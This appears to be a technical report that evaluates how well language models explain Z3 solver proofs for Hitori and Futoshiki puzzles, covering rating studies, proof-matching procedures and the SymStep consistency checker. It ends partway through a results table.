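The model that Pacheco and colleagues tested was DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model from early 2025. For each deduction, the prompt contained:

- the proof in Z3's notation
- the meaning of its rule clauses in English, such as "r1c5 and r2c5 cannot both be shaded because they share an edge"
- cells already known to be shaded or unshaded
- the conclusion, that is, whether the cell in question was shaded
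- a request for an explanation that a human would understand

Three worked examples, each with a proof and a suitable explanation, came before this. Pacheco and colleagues tried two versions of the prompt. One listed every cell settled so far (full history), and the other listed only the cells relevant to the deduction (filtered history). They say that the prompt also included two previous solution steps, but the printed template has no place for them.

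In one of the worked examples, the list of settled cells wrongly labels three neighbours of a cell "unshaded". The proof depends on all three being shaded, and the sample explanation correctly describes them that way. This mismatch could teach a model to ignore the list or to confuse the two colours. The paper doesn't mention the mistake, so its effect is unknown.

In the simplest cases, the prompt leaves the model little to work out. For example, the prompt already states in English that r1c5 is shaded, that r1c5 and r2c5 can't both be shaded, and that r2c5 is unshaded. The third statement follows from the first two, so the model only has to join them. In a longer deduction, the proof contributes more because it shows which clauses to combine, in what order, and what follows at each stage.

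### The ratings

Pacheco and colleagues sampled five steps from each of 55 puzzles, 275 in all. They divided them into "trivial" steps, which typically come early in a solution, and "complex" steps from near the end. Two raters scored each explanation from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on six criteria:

- *Correctness*: the explanation is correct.
- *Relevance*: it uses only facts needed to understand the step.
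- *Completeness*: it covers all the clauses in the proof that a good explanation needs.
- *Falsities*: it contains untrue assertions, so a low score is good.
- *Clarity*: it is lucid and helps the reader understand the proof.
- *Conciseness*: it is reasonably short and avoids repetition.

The average scores were:

| Criterion | Trivial, full history | Trivial, filtered history | Complex, full history | Complex, filtered history |
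|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.96 | 3.34 | 4.48 | 4.40 |
| Relevance | 4.02 | 3.88 | 4.74 | 4.40 |
| Completeness | 4.24 | 3.94 | 4.44 | 4.52 |
| Falsities | 2.52 | 2.40 | 1.42 | 1.64 |
| Clarity | 4.24 | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.34 |
| Conciseness | 3.82 | 4.22 | 3.12 | 3.28 |

Surprisingly, the model explained the trivial steps less correctly than the complex ones. Pacheco and colleagues found that its language was often imprecise when the proof was very short, and that it tended to "overthink" and add things that weren't true. They also note that the worked examples are more like the complex steps. None of the three examples has a single-literal proof, which is all that Z3 gives for a sandwiched cell. With such a proof, the model has to reconstruct the argument for the lemma.

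Raters who knew the puzzles and could see the proofs gave trivial and complex steps nearly the same clarity scores, although the correctness scores differed by more than a point. Because the less correct explanations seemed about as clear as the others, a reader without the proof would probably get little warning from the writing that something was wrong.

The raters agreed only moderately about the correctness of trivial steps, with a weighted kappa of 0.42, compared with 0.60 for complex steps. With full history, kappa was 0.55 for trivial steps and 0.63 for complex ones; with filtered history, it was 0.27 and 0.57. Agreement was therefore lowest on trivial steps with filtered history, where filtering seemed to help, raising average correctness from 2.96 to 3.34. Both raters gave higher correctness scores with filtered history, but the paper reports no test of whether the difference could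 be due to chance.

The averages for individual raters, with the two histories combined, show how much depended on who was scoring:

| Rater | Correctness | Relevance | Completeness | Falsities | Clarity | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (trivial steps) | 2.60 | 3.00 | 3.48 | 3.40 | 3.88 | 3.84 |
| B (trivial steps) | 3.56 | 4.88 | 4.88 | 1.68 | 4.80 | 4.28 |
| C (complex steps) | 4.52 | 4.92 | 4.72 | 1.56 | 4.36 | 4.56 |
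| D (complex steps) | 4.36 | 4.28 | 4.28 | 1.60 | 4.20 | 1.96 |

Two people rated the trivial steps and two others rated the complex ones. The higher rate of falsities on trivial steps comes entirely from one rater. The other rater of those steps gave an average of 1.68, close to the 1.56 and 1.60 for complex steps. The lower correctness of trivial steps is better supported, since both of their raters gave lower correctness scores than either rater of the complex steps. Even so, part of the gap may come from differences in how strict the raters were.

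The criteria weren't independent either. One rater of the trivial steps treated everything in an incorrect explanation as unhelpful to the conclusion, which also lowered the relevance score. For complex steps, the average conciseness score was middling, about 3.2, because one rater found the explanations concise and another found them much too long.

The ratings also probably cover about 100 explanations, rather than the full sample of 275. In each of the four settings, every rater's published average is a multiple of 0.04, as it would be if each rater had scored 25 explanations. The individual raters' averages also don't quite reproduce the main scores (for trivial steps with filtered history, they give a correctness of 3.24, not 3.34), but these differences are too small to change the overall pattern.

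The label "complex" is loose. Pacheco and colleagues chose the complex steps from near the end of the solution, but late steps can be simple. In the 5×5 example, the last proof they print needs only one rule clause and one settled cell. They report no proof length or number of inferences that separates the complex steps from the others, so the scores don't show how explanation quality changes as proofs get longer.

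### Did the proof help?

The study can't show whether the proofs helped, because every prompt contained one. The high scores on complex steps might come from the proof, the English meanings of the clauses, the conclusion, or the model's own ability to reason about Hitori. To isolate the proof's effect, the same model would need to explain the same deductions with and without it, and raters would need to score both versions without knowing which was which.

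The earlier Sudoku ratings can't replace the missing comparison because Maiya and colleagues used a different model, puzzle and set of questions, and their model had to solve the whole grid before explaining it. Pacheco and colleagues do give one informal comparison, for a 4×4 Futoshiki, a puzzle in which the player places numbers subject to inequality signs. They say the model could solve it without Z3's proofs but "could not satisfactorily explain the solution by itself". They don't print the unaided explanation or report any ratings of it.

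The paper's authors rated the explanations themselves. They knew Hitori and could read Z3's notation, which the task requires, but they were judging their own system's output. Ratings from independent experts would be stronger evidence, and ratings from ordinary puzzle solvers would show whether the explanations help the people they are meant for.

People also compared each explanation with the proof. Relevance and completeness come closest to measuring agreement with the proof, because they concern whether the explanation uses the right facts and clauses. But each is a single score for the whole explanation, and no program matched the explanation's steps to steps in the proof. A low completeness score shows that something is missing, but not what. Correctness is broader, since a false claim or a true claim with inadequate cited premises could lower it.

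### A similar test with a human baseline

The Hitori study has no human-written explanations for comparison, so it is hard to know how good a score of 4.4 is. *ProofTeller* (Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues, 2025) included such a baseline in a similar test on other subjects. The test used 150 proofs from automated reasoners about biological cells, recipes and drone flights. Language models had to pick out each proof's key steps, summarise it, and write a short message for a particular reader, such as a drone pilot. Two graduate students did the same tasks by hand.

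Five raters then scored the students' texts and those of four models. One criterion was faithfulness, meaning how far the proof supports every statement in the text. The students' summaries averaged 4.80 out of 5 and the models' between 3.76 and 4.00. For the short messages, the students averaged 4.96 and the models between 3.67 and 4.44. The raters agreed closely on the faithfulness of the summaries, with a kappa of 0.81. Even with a correct proof in the prompt, these models reported it less accurately than the students did. The models were smaller or cheaper ones from 2024 and 2025, so current models may do better.

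Some errors were logical. Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly wrote that two categories were equivalent when the proof showed only that one was contained in the other. Other errors were in which steps the models selected. When asked for the key steps, most models mostly chose those close to the conclusion, while the students chose steps from all parts of the proof. In the drone proofs, this led to messages that gave a numerical warning level but left out what was wrong with the drone.

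Choosing which proof steps to include should matter less in Hitori, where most staged proofs are short enough for the model to include every step. The completeness scores for complex steps, 4.44 and 4.52, fit this, as does one rater's complaint that the explanations were too long. The logical errors are more relevant, because a Hitori explanation can also cover every clause and still state one wrongly.

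### Follow-up work

Pacheco and colleagues described their system as incomplete and said that full results, including human studies, were forthcoming. These results do not appear to have been published yet. The ACL Anthology's page for Maria Leonor Pacheco lists four papers from 2026, and none is about puzzle proofs. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with a newer model, or with a condition in which the model isn't given the proof.

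The paper prints Z3's proofs and ChatGPT-4o's explanations for most of the cells in its 5×5 example. Readers can compare the two line by line, but these explanations aren't a sample of the DeepSeek R1 explanations that the raters scored.

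## Comparing published explanations with their proofs line by line

The four comparisons below use proofs and explanations that Pacheco and colleagues print side by side. Three are for cells in their 5×5 Hitori puzzle, and one is for a cell in their Futoshiki puzzle. Pacheco and colleagues don't mark up the explanations, so the marks in the tables are this report's reading of the printed text, not a result of their study.

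The explanations in these four pairs don't match their proofs, but this isn't typical. Many of the printed explanations cover deductions that need only one rule clause, such as those for r3c3 and r5c2 (the cells in row 3, column 3 and row 5, column 2), and these match their proofs.

### A matching procedure

The comparison takes four stages.

1. *List what the proof contains.* Sort its starting points into rules of the puzzle, cells already settled and the assumption to be refuted. Then list every result that the proof derives from them.
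2. *Split the explanation into steps.* Each step makes one claim and has its own cited premises. One sentence may contain several steps.
3. *Match the steps to the proof.* For each claim, look for a rule or a derived result about the same cells. The order may differ, provided that no step relies on a later one.
4. *Mark the differences.*

The marks are:

- *Supported*: the claim follows from its cited premises alone.
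- *Unsupported*: it doesn't.
- *Reversed*: the proof derives the opposite claim.
- *Missing*: the proof uses a premise or result that the explanation leaves out.
- *Extra*: the explanation uses a premise or makes a claim that isn't in the proof.

"Supported" and "unsupported" describe the logic of the step, while the other marks describe how the explanation differs from the proof. A step can be reversed and still be supported, as two of the examples show.

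People often leave a rule unnamed when it is obvious. If a model writes "r1c5 is shaded, so r2c5 is unshaded" about two cells that share an edge, it is fair to count the separation rule as cited. Filling in less obvious premises would defeat the purpose of the comparison, which is to find premises the explanation leaves out.

Splitting the text carries a similar risk, since whoever does it may correct a mistake without noticing. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding the first error in a mathematical proof written in English. A language model divides the proof into smaller steps, with instructions to keep the original conclusions, cases and calculations and not to correct them. The same rule is needed here because one of the errors below is a single wrong word that an editor would fix.

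The first stage depends on how much detail the solver records. *Proofs for SMT* (Bjørner, 2022), a set of slides, lists as a limitation that Z3's older proof format, the one in the Hitori paper, "does not parse back", so a program that compares proofs needs its own reader for them. Z3's newer format is a flat list of assumed and inferred clauses, which is easier to divide into lines. However, many of its inferences are labelled only "rup", which means that unit resolution can confirm the clause from those already listed but doesn't identify which ones are needed. The matching needs the inputs of each step, which the older format names.

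Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, automatically compared the sentences of a model's reasoning with a known proof for short problems such as "Each cat is a carnivore. Every carnivore is not herbivorous. Fae is a cat." They generated the problems from logical formulas with a simple grammar, so a program could turn each sentence of the reasoning back into a formula. The program then checked whether the claim was provable from earlier ones, whether it took one inference or several, and whether it led towards the goal. Explanations of Hitori deductions are written in free English, so the comparisons below are done by hand.

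### r1c4: a proof with no reasons in it

The cell r1c4 lies between two 3s, so Z3's proof that it is unshaded consists only of the literal c01_04, which comes from the sandwich lemma. ChatGPT-4o's explanation has three steps before its conclusion.

| Step in the explanation | Counterpart in the proof | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| r1c4 lies between two 3s in its row | None | Extra (and true) |
| By the sandwich lemma, r1c4 must be unshaded | c01_04 | Supported |
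| Shading r1c4 would allow both 3s to stay unshaded, which breaks uniqueness | None | Extra, unsupported |

The second step would have been enough. The third is meant to explain why the lemma is true, but the word "allow" makes the explanation invalid. The separation rule allows both 3s to be unshaded whatever the colour of r1c4, so that is no reason to leave r1c4 unshaded. The word should be "force", because if r1c4 were shaded, the separation rule would force both of its neighbours to be unshaded, which the uniqueness rule forbids.

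The model cites the uniqueness rule and supposes that r1c4 is shaded. These premises don't produce a contradiction on their own, because both hold if the left 3 is unshaded and the right 3 is shaded. The explanation omits the separation rule, which excludes that arrangement.

A Hitori player would probably read "allow" as "force". Pacheco and colleagues attribute much of their raters' disagreement about trivial steps to how lenient each rater was towards imprecise language, and two careful raters could score this sentence differently for the same reason.

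The one-literal proof isn't enough to check the explanation of r1c4. Running Z3 again without the sandwich lemma should fix this by producing a refutation like the one for the row 3 5 3. That refutation derives both "the left 3 is unshaded" and "the right 3 is unshaded", and the explanation of r1c4 derives neither.

### r1c2: a cell that is unshaded and then shaded

The proof for r1c2 is longer. It assumes that the cell is shaded and uses five rule clauses:

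- (c01_02 ∨ c01_03), by separation
- (c01_02 ∨ c02_02), by separation
- (¬c01_03 ∨ ¬c01_05), by uniqueness in row 1
- (¬c02_02 ∨ ¬c02_05), by uniqueness in row 2
- (c01_05 ∨ c02_05), by separation

It uses these to derive that r2c2 is unshaded, r2c5 is shaded, r1c3 is unshaded and r1c5 is shaded. The two shaded cells share an edge, which is the contradiction.

The clauses also confirm part of the model's description of the grid. There is a uniqueness clause for r2c2 and r2c5 only because they contain the same number. The description gives that number as 3, which has to be checked against the grid because the encoding doesn't keep the numbers after the clauses are generated.

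| Step in the explanation | Counterpart in the proof | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Suppose r1c2 is shaded | The assumption, ¬c01_02 | Matches |
| r1c3 is unshaded, by separation | c01_03 | Supported |
| r1c5 is shaded, because r1c3 has the same number | ¬c01_05 | Supported |
| r2c2 is unshaded, because it is next to r1c2 | c02_02 | Supported |
| r2c2 and r2c5 have the same number, so one of them is shaded | The uniqueness clause for row 2 | Supported |
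| r2c5 is unshaded, because r1c5 is shaded | ¬c02_05 | Reversed, supported |
| r1c5 and r2c5 are both shaded, which breaks separation | The final contradiction | Unsupported |
| None | r2c5 is shaded, because r2c2 is unshaded | Missing |

The last two sentences of the argument contradict each other. In the first, r2c5 "must remain unshaded"; in the second, this "leads to" r1c5 and r2c5 both being shaded.

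The sentence that disagrees with the proof is sound, and the error is in the step after it. If r1c5 is shaded, its neighbour r2c5 must be unshaded. A valid contradiction follows, because r2c2 and r2c5 would then both be unshaded with the same number, which breaks uniqueness. The explanation instead gives the contradiction from the end of the proof, which requires r2c5 to be shaded.

To correct the text, both the word "unshaded" and the reason have to change. If only the word changed, the text would read that r2c5 must be shaded because r1c5 is, but a shaded r1c5 requires r2c5 to be unshaded. In the proof, r2c5 must be shaded because r2c2 is unshaded and has the same number.

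The conclusion is still correct, so checking only the answer would have missed the faulty step. It also has a short direct proof. Since r1c5 and r2c5 share an edge, at least one of them is unshaded. If r1c5 is unshaded, then r1c3 must be shaded. If r2c5 is unshaded, then r2c2 must be shaded. Both r1c3 and r2c2 are neighbours of r1c2, so r1c2 is unshaded in either case.

The same model did not make this mistake with r2c3, which has an almost identical proof. It shares three of its five rule clauses with the proof for r1c2 and derives the same four results. For r2c3, the model wrote that r2c5 must be shaded because r2c2 has the same number and is unshaded, and every step matches the proof. The error for r1c2 therefore doesn't show that the model couldn't follow a proof with this structure, but one example of each is too few to estimate how often it makes such errors.

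### Why entailment is an empty test inside a refutation

A program checking the r1c2 explanation would need a test to apply to each step. An obvious choice is to use Z3 to determine whether the step's claim follows from the rules of the puzzle and the assumption that r1c2 is shaded.

The entailment test would pass every step, including the faulty one. The solver tests whether a claim follows by adding its negation to the earlier statements and looking for a contradiction. In a refutation, those statements already contradict one another, so the solver will find a contradiction whatever the claim is.

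Both values of r2c5 pass in this way, and it takes no exotic logic to derive them:

- r1c2 is shaded, so r2c2 is unshaded, so r2c5 is *shaded* (uniqueness).
- r1c2 is shaded, so r1c3 is unshaded, so r1c5 is shaded, so r2c5 is *unshaded* (separation).

Claims unrelated to the argument also pass. The solver would confirm both that r5c5 is shaded and that it is unshaded.

Leaving out the assumption doesn't help. The checker would then test whether each claim follows from the puzzle alone, which means whether it is true in the puzzle's one solution. In that solution, r1c3 and r2c5 are unshaded while r1c5 and r2c2 are shaded, so two of the proof's four derived results are false. The checker would reject both, even though they follow correctly from the proof's false assumption.

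The table compares these tests with the test for local support. The last row lists the premise required for the model's final contradiction.

| Claim in the explanation | Follows from the puzzle alone? | Follows from the puzzle and the assumption? | Follows from its cited premises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1c3 is unshaded | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| r1c5 is shaded | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| r2c2 is unshaded | No | Yes | Yes |
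| r2c5 is unshaded | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| r2c5 is shaded | No | Yes | No |

Only the last column separates the faulty step from the sound ones. The faulty claim fails the first test, but so does the sound claim that r2c2 is unshaded. Rewriting each claim as a conditional, such as "if r1c2 is shaded, then r2c5 is shaded", doesn't help, because r1c2 is unshaded and the puzzle therefore entails every conditional that begins this way.

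Each step inside a refutation must follow from its cited premises alone. Those premises must also be consistent with one another, because any claim follows from contradictory premises. For example, the step "r2c5 is unshaded" cites the premises that r1c5 is shaded and that r1c5 and r2c5 can't both be shaded. These are consistent, and together they imply that r2c5 is unshaded. The final step is the exception, since its premises are supposed to contradict one another. The checker should confirm that they do, and that each is a rule, a settled cell, the assumption or a claim that an earlier step established.

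Explanations that cite rules vaguely make this harder. If a step cites "the rules of Hitori" along with the assumption, its premises are contradictory again, so the checker has to narrow a named rule to the cells the step mentions.

Using all the earlier steps as premises is also too lenient. Saparov and He count a claim as valid if it is provable from the ones before it, which suits their problems because they don't involve assuming the opposite of the goal. For r1c2, their criterion would accept "r2c5 is shaded" because it follows from two earlier steps, that r2c2 is unshaded and that one of r2c2 and r2c5 is shaded. But the model didn't use those steps to derive the claim, and it had concluded the opposite between those steps and the claim.

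Wang and colleagues describe a related difficulty with mathematical proofs. If someone argues from *a* to *b* and then from *b* to *c*, a powerful prover may prove *c* directly from *a*, which doesn't show whether the two steps in the argument are valid. Their system therefore breaks proofs into small transitions. On 350 olympiad problems, the full system with GPT-5.4 identified the first faulty step, or correctly reported that there was none, 81.43% of the time. Without the small transitions, this fell to 60.86%.

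The size of that drop is hard to interpret. GPT-5.4 scored 72.29% when Wang and colleagues just asked it to find the error, so the system without small transitions did worse than no system. Some of the drop may come from running the remaining components on large steps, which they weren't designed for. Wang and colleagues also check each new fact against the assumptions and facts accumulated so far, and inside a refutation this test can be as uninformative as the one above.

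### r5c4: a valid explanation that departs from the proof

The proof that r5c4 is unshaded uses seven rule clauses, including one from the Unshaded Neighbor lemma, which requires r1c4 to have an unshaded neighbour. ChatGPT-4o's explanation uses the same seven clauses, but differently. Both start by assuming that r5c4 is shaded.

| Clause | Use in the proof | Use in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
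| r4c4 and r5c4 can't both be shaded | r4c4 is unshaded | Same |
| r2c4 and r4c4 have the same number | r2c4 is shaded | Same |
| r5c3 and r5c4 can't both be shaded | r5c3 is unshaded | Same |
| r1c3 and r5c3 have the same number | r1c3 is shaded | Same |
| r2c4 and r2c5 can't both be shaded | r2c5 is unshaded | Same |
| r1c4 needs an unshaded neighbour | r1c5 is unshaded | Contradiction: r1c3, r1c5 and r2c4 are all shaded |
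| r1c5 and r2c5 have the same number | Contradiction: both are unshaded | r1c5 is shaded |

The first five results are the same in the proof and the explanation. Only r1c5 is then left to settle, and two clauses require opposite values for it. The first requires r1c5 to be unshaded because the other two neighbours of r1c4 are shaded. The second requires it to be shaded because r2c5 is unshaded and has the same number. Z3 used the first clause to assign r1c5 a value, which violated the second, while the model used the clauses in the reverse order.

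Both arguments are valid, but strict step matching would reject the explanation for two reasons. It has r1c5 shaded where the proof has it unshaded, and it ends with a different broken rule. The correct marks for "r1c5 is shaded" are "reversed" and "supported".

The claim "r2c5 is unshaded" in the explanation of r1c2 has the same two marks. But in the explanation of r5c4, the model keeps r1c5 shaded and reaches a contradiction that depends on that, while in the explanation of r1c2, it drops its claim about r2c5 and uses the opposite. A checker can therefore use "reversed" to decide where to look, but the verdict depends on whether later steps use the claim as the model stated it.

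The two refutations for the row 3 5 3 differ in the same way. Such reversals are probably common, because when a refutation ends with two clauses that require opposite values for one cell, either clause can set the cell's value and the other is then violated.

Saparov and He concluded that strict matching may underestimate a model's reasoning ability, even when each problem has only one intended proof. They ran 48 experiments of 400 problems each on GPT-3 and related models from 2022. Their strictest measure accepted a proof only if it reached the answer through the exact steps of the reference proof. This measure corresponded poorly to how often the models got the answer right, while the most permissive measure, which allowed any valid step, corresponded best. The models sometimes skipped a step that the reference spelled out, as people do.

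The explanation of r5c4 has a small flaw that comparing only the results wouldn't reveal. It uses "we're assuming" for the claim that r4c4 is unshaded, but that claim follows from the assumption about r5c4. The wording does no harm here because the explanation derives the claim two sentences earlier. In a longer argument, calling a claim an assumption when it needs to be derived could hide a missing step.

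An explanation can also follow a fairly long proof exactly. The explanation for r4c2 uses two clauses from the Unshaded Neighbor lemma, one uniqueness clause and three settled cells. It derives the same two results as the proof, that r5c1 and r3c1 are unshaded, and ends with the same contradiction.

### Futoshiki r3c1: an extra inequality and a missing chain

The last pair concerns a 4×4 Futoshiki, in which each row and column must contain the numbers 1 to 4 once each. The goal is to show that r3c1 is 2, which Pacheco and colleagues call the key step of the puzzle. They attribute the explanation to "ChatGPT o4" and present it as an example of promising preliminary results.

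The encoding uses "at least" variables: x_3_1_2 is true when r3c1 is at least 2, and x_3_1_3 is true when it is at least 3. The cell contains a 2 when x_3_1_2 is true and x_3_1_3 is false. The goal is to prove that r3c1 is 2, so its negation is the two-literal clause (x_3_1_3 ∨ ¬x_3_1_2). In Hitori, the negated goal is always a single literal, but here the proof gets a single literal only by combining the clause with the earlier result that r3c1 is at least 2.

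In ordinary numbers, the proof starts from what the givens and earlier deductions have established: r1c1 is 4, r1c2 is 2, r1c3 is 1, and r3c1 and r3c2 are each at least 2.

1. r3c1 isn't 4, because r1c1 is 4.
2. r3c1 is at least 3, because it is at least 2 and, by assumption, isn't 2. It must therefore be 3.
3. r4c3 is at least 2, because r1c3 is the 1 in that column.
4. r3c3 is at least 3, because it has to be greater than r4c3.
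5. r3c2 is at least 3, because it is at least 2 and r1c2 is the 2 in that column.
6. r3c2 and r3c3 are both 4, because r3c1 is the 3 in that row.
7. A row can't contain two 4s.

The explanation reaches the same contradiction, but part of the route is missing.

| Step in the explanation | Counterpart in the proof | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| r3c1 isn't 4, because r1c1 is 4 | Line 1 | Supported |
| Suppose r3c1 is 3 | Line 2 | Matches |
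| r2c1 is 1 or 2, because it is less than r3c1 | None | Extra, supported |
| r3c2 is at least 3, because it is greater than r2c2 | Line 5, for a different reason | Extra premise, unsupported |
| r3c2 is at least 3, because r1c2 is 2 | Line 5 | Supported together with the inequality |
| None | Lines 3 and 4 | Missing |
| r3c2 must be 4 | Line 6 | Supported |
| r3c3 must be 4 | Line 6 | Unsupported |
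| Row 3 would contain two 4s | Line 7 | Supported |
| r3c1 must be 2, because 1 and 4 are already excluded | The goal | Supported, but nothing in the explanation excludes 1 |

No clause in the proof mentions r2c1, and nothing later in the explanation depends on it. Z3 includes only the clauses it used, so the proof can't show whether the puzzle has an inequality sign between r2c1 and r3c1, and readers have to check the grid. If the sign is there, the explanation leaves out its one useful consequence, which is that a cell greater than its neighbour can't be 1. The last step lacks this reason.

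The two steps about r3c2 show why premises sometimes have to be tested together. An inequality with r2c2 proves only that r3c2 is at least 2, because r2c2 might be 1. The 2 in r1c2 rules out 2 for r3c2 but leaves 1 possible. Each of the model's inferences fails by itself, but the two premises together prove that r3c2 is at least 3.

The serious omission concerns r3c3. According to the explanation, "these constraints" force both r3c2 and r3c3 to be at least 4, but none of the constraints listed involves column 3. For example, row 3 could be 3, 4, 2, 1 without contradicting anything in the explanation, since r3c1 is 3 and r3c2 is 4, as required, and no number repeats. The proof rules out this row with a step missing from the explanation. If r3c3 were 2, r4c3 would have to be 1, but column 3 already has a 1 at the top.

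The prompt may have contributed to this. Pacheco and colleagues gave the model the proof and the meaning of the variables, but they explained only a few of the clauses. The one they quote means that r3c1 and r3c3 can't both be 3. They don't say whether they also explained the clause linking r3c3 to r4c3.

The model also makes a smaller error about where its premises come from. It describes the 4 in r1c1 and the 2 in r1c2 as given. According to Pacheco and colleagues, row 1 started without these two numbers, and an inequality sign determined their positions. Both placements were deduced earlier, so a complete explanation of the puzzle would have to justify them.

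### How serious each mark is

The tables treat a clumsy word and a missing argument alike, as unsupported steps. A grading prompt in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) offers a way to separate them. When a proof fails, the grader has to put the fault into one of three categories:

- *Genuine gap*: the step lacks a justification, and supplying one would take a substantial new argument.
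- *Acceptable elision*: the step is correct, and the missing justification is routine.
- *Local repair*: the justification is wrong, but a small amount of work would put it right.

The sentence about r1c4 needs a local repair that replaces "allow" with "force" and names the separation rule. The end of the r1c2 explanation also needs a local repair, either a new reason for r2c5 or a different final contradiction. Just before that, the explanation doesn't name the separation rule, but this omission is acceptable.

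The chain missing from the Futoshiki explanation is harder to classify, but "genuine gap" seems a better description than "local repair". An experienced player might call it a local repair because it takes two short inferences to fill. But those inferences are much of what makes this the key step, and a reader who couldn't already see them would learn little from the explanation.

Graders also have to decide how to mark a valid inference from a bad premise. Under the annotation guide for *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step-by-step checking in mathematics, a step is incorrect if it is "based in any way on an incorrect past step". The guide's example is a step that does correct arithmetic on a wrong number from the previous step. By this standard, "row 3 would contain two 4s" is an error in the Futoshiki explanation because it relies on the unsupported claim about r3c3, whereas the procedure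 above marks it as supported.

Marking only the faulty step helps a reader repair the explanation, while also marking the steps built on it shows how much is still unproved. A checker can provide both by first judging each step on its cited premises, then going through the explanation in order and flagging every step that depends on an unsupported one. In the Futoshiki explanation, the second pass flags the contradiction and the conclusion.

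### An error in the prompt itself

The same comparison works on the three demonstrations in the Hitori study's prompt. The proof, the list of settled cells and the sample explanation agree in two of them, but not in the one with the mislabelled neighbours.

Its proof is about r5c3, which must have at least one unshaded neighbour among r4c3, r5c2, r5c4 and r6c3. The proof starts from the premise that the first three are shaded, written as (not c04_03), (not c05_02) and (not c05_04), and concludes that r6c3 is unshaded. But the line giving the model the facts known before the step lists all three as unshaded.

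If that line were true, the deduction would fail. With three unshaded neighbours, r5c3 would already satisfy the rule, which would then allow r6c3 to be either colour. The demonstration also contradicts a reminder later in the prompt that "not" before a cell's variable means the cell is shaded.

A program could have caught this without doing any logical inference. It would only need to read the single-cell facts marked "asserted" in the proof, exclude the negated goal, and compare the rest with the list of settled cells.

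## Checking that each claim is consistent with earlier ones: SymStep

Comparing an explanation with a proof by hand is slow, and someone has to produce the proof first. SymStep, which Usmanova and colleagues built, needs neither a proof nor the puzzle's solution. It automatically checks a language model's claims while the model is solving the puzzle, but only for contradictions with previously accepted claims.

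### One claim per turn

SymStep works mainly on logic-grid puzzles. On each turn the model writes one claim in a fixed format that names a person, an attribute and a value, for example "DEDUCE: Bob, color, Blue". To deny a value, the model writes NOT before it. The format has no field for the reason behind a claim.

A program keeps a table that lists, for every person and attribute, the values still possible. At the start, every value is possible for everyone. The program then treats each claim as follows:

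1. If the claim gives a person a value that is no longer on that person's list, the program rejects it and tells the model what the contradiction is.
2. If the value is still on the list, the program deletes the person's other values and deletes this value from everyone else's list, since no two people share a value.
3. If the claim denies a value, the program deletes it from that person's list only.
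4. Whenever a list shrinks to one value, the program fills that value in and deletes it from the other lists, which may settle more of the table.
5. If a list becomes empty, the program rejects the claim.

In this description, the clues are in the model's prompt, not in the table, and the model has to work out what follows from them. The model therefore doesn't have to translate the clues into formulas, but the program can't compare a claim with a clue.

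One of the paper's own puzzles shows what the table can catch. Adam, Beth and Chris each have a different drink (tea, coffee or water) and a different job (doctor, teacher or engineer). There are five clues:

1. Adam drinks tea.
2. The doctor drinks coffee.
3. Beth is not the engineer.
4. Chris is not the doctor.
5. Adam is not the teacher.

Usmanova and colleagues show an example of free-form reasoning that correctly concludes that Adam is the engineer and Chris the teacher, then swaps the two jobs in the final answer. SymStep would reject the swap because "teacher" is no longer on Adam's list once the program has accepted "engineer". The Hitori explanation for r1c2 contradicted itself in a similar way.

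However, that explanation was a refutation, which SymStep's fixed format cannot express. The table would record the false assumption as a fact, and the model has no command to withdraw it. The model has to do such reasoning outside the format and state only the result.

### A wrong grid that passes every check

In the solution to the puzzle above, Adam is the engineer and drinks tea, Beth is the doctor and drinks coffee, and Chris is the teacher and drinks water. Suppose the model starts with "Chris drinks coffee", which no clue supports.

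| Claim | Basis in the clues | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Chris drinks coffee | None (and it is false) | Accepts it, leaving tea and water for Adam and Beth |
| Adam drinks tea | Clue 1 | Accepts it and fills in water for Beth |
| Beth is the doctor | Clues 1, 2 and 4 | Accepts it, leaving teacher and engineer for Adam and Chris |
| Adam is the engineer | Clue 5, now that Beth is the doctor | Accepts it, fills in teacher for Chris and declares the puzzle solved |

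Only the first claim is wrong, but the finished grid has a doctor who drinks water, which breaks clue 2. The program can't detect this because nothing in the table links drinks to jobs.

If the model later worked out from the clues that Beth drinks coffee, the program would reject that true claim as a contradiction. The feedback could make this worse because, according to the published prompts, the program responds to any claim it accepts, including a false one, with "Correct deduction accepted". Even "Chris is the doctor", which contradicts clue 4, would be accepted as a first claim.

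Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that the program guarantees consistency but not entailment. Ali and colleagues use the stronger test of entailment, which would reject "Chris drinks coffee" because the clues force Beth to be the coffee drinker.

The published rules do not fully guarantee even consistency. The model could deny, one at a time, that Adam, Beth and Chris drink tea. The program would accept all three denials because coffee and water would remain on each person's list, even though one of them must drink tea. It would detect a problem only when the model next gave someone a drink. It would then reject that claim, even if it was true, and keep the false denial.

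SymStep also accepts lucky guesses. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) describes steps in the visible reasoning of OpenAI's o1 models that rule out three of five houses for a person and then choose one of the remaining two without ruling out the other. The choice was right, but the stated reasons didn't support it. In SymStep, the model would state only the choice, and the program would accept it. A complete SymStep run can therefore consist entirely of true claims and contain no justification to check.

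### Hints about what to settle next

A variant called SymStep+G adds a hint after each accepted claim. The program finds the unsettled pair of person and attribute with the fewest values left and lists those values, as in "Blake's drink must be one of: {Coffee, Juice}". Constraint-puzzle solvers often use the same rule to choose what to try next, because fewer options mean fewer cases to consider.

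Usmanova and colleagues say that a hint lists candidates and not the answer, but two of the four hints in their sample transcript contain a single value. One gives red as the color of Alice's house, which follows by elimination because the other two colors are taken. The other gives a cat as Alice's pet, although the transcript shows no earlier claim about pets. That conclusion requires the clue that the person in the red house has a cat.

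The transcript is abridged and may omit a claim that explains this hint. If not, the program uses the clues in some way that the paper doesn't describe, and the hints supply part of the model's reasoning. The number of turns suggests that hints don't usually do this. If the table contains no clues, settling one attribute for four people takes at least three claims, so the 14 puzzles in the paper's main set need at least 6.4 claims each on average. The paper reports about seven model calls per puzzle.

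### Results on small puzzles

The outside test used ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles that Lin and colleagues generated. Its puzzles have two to six houses and two to six attributes. Usmanova and colleagues used four of the smaller sizes and ran Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, once on each puzzle.

| Houses × attributes | Possible grids | Solved without hints | Solved with hints |
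|---|---|---|---|
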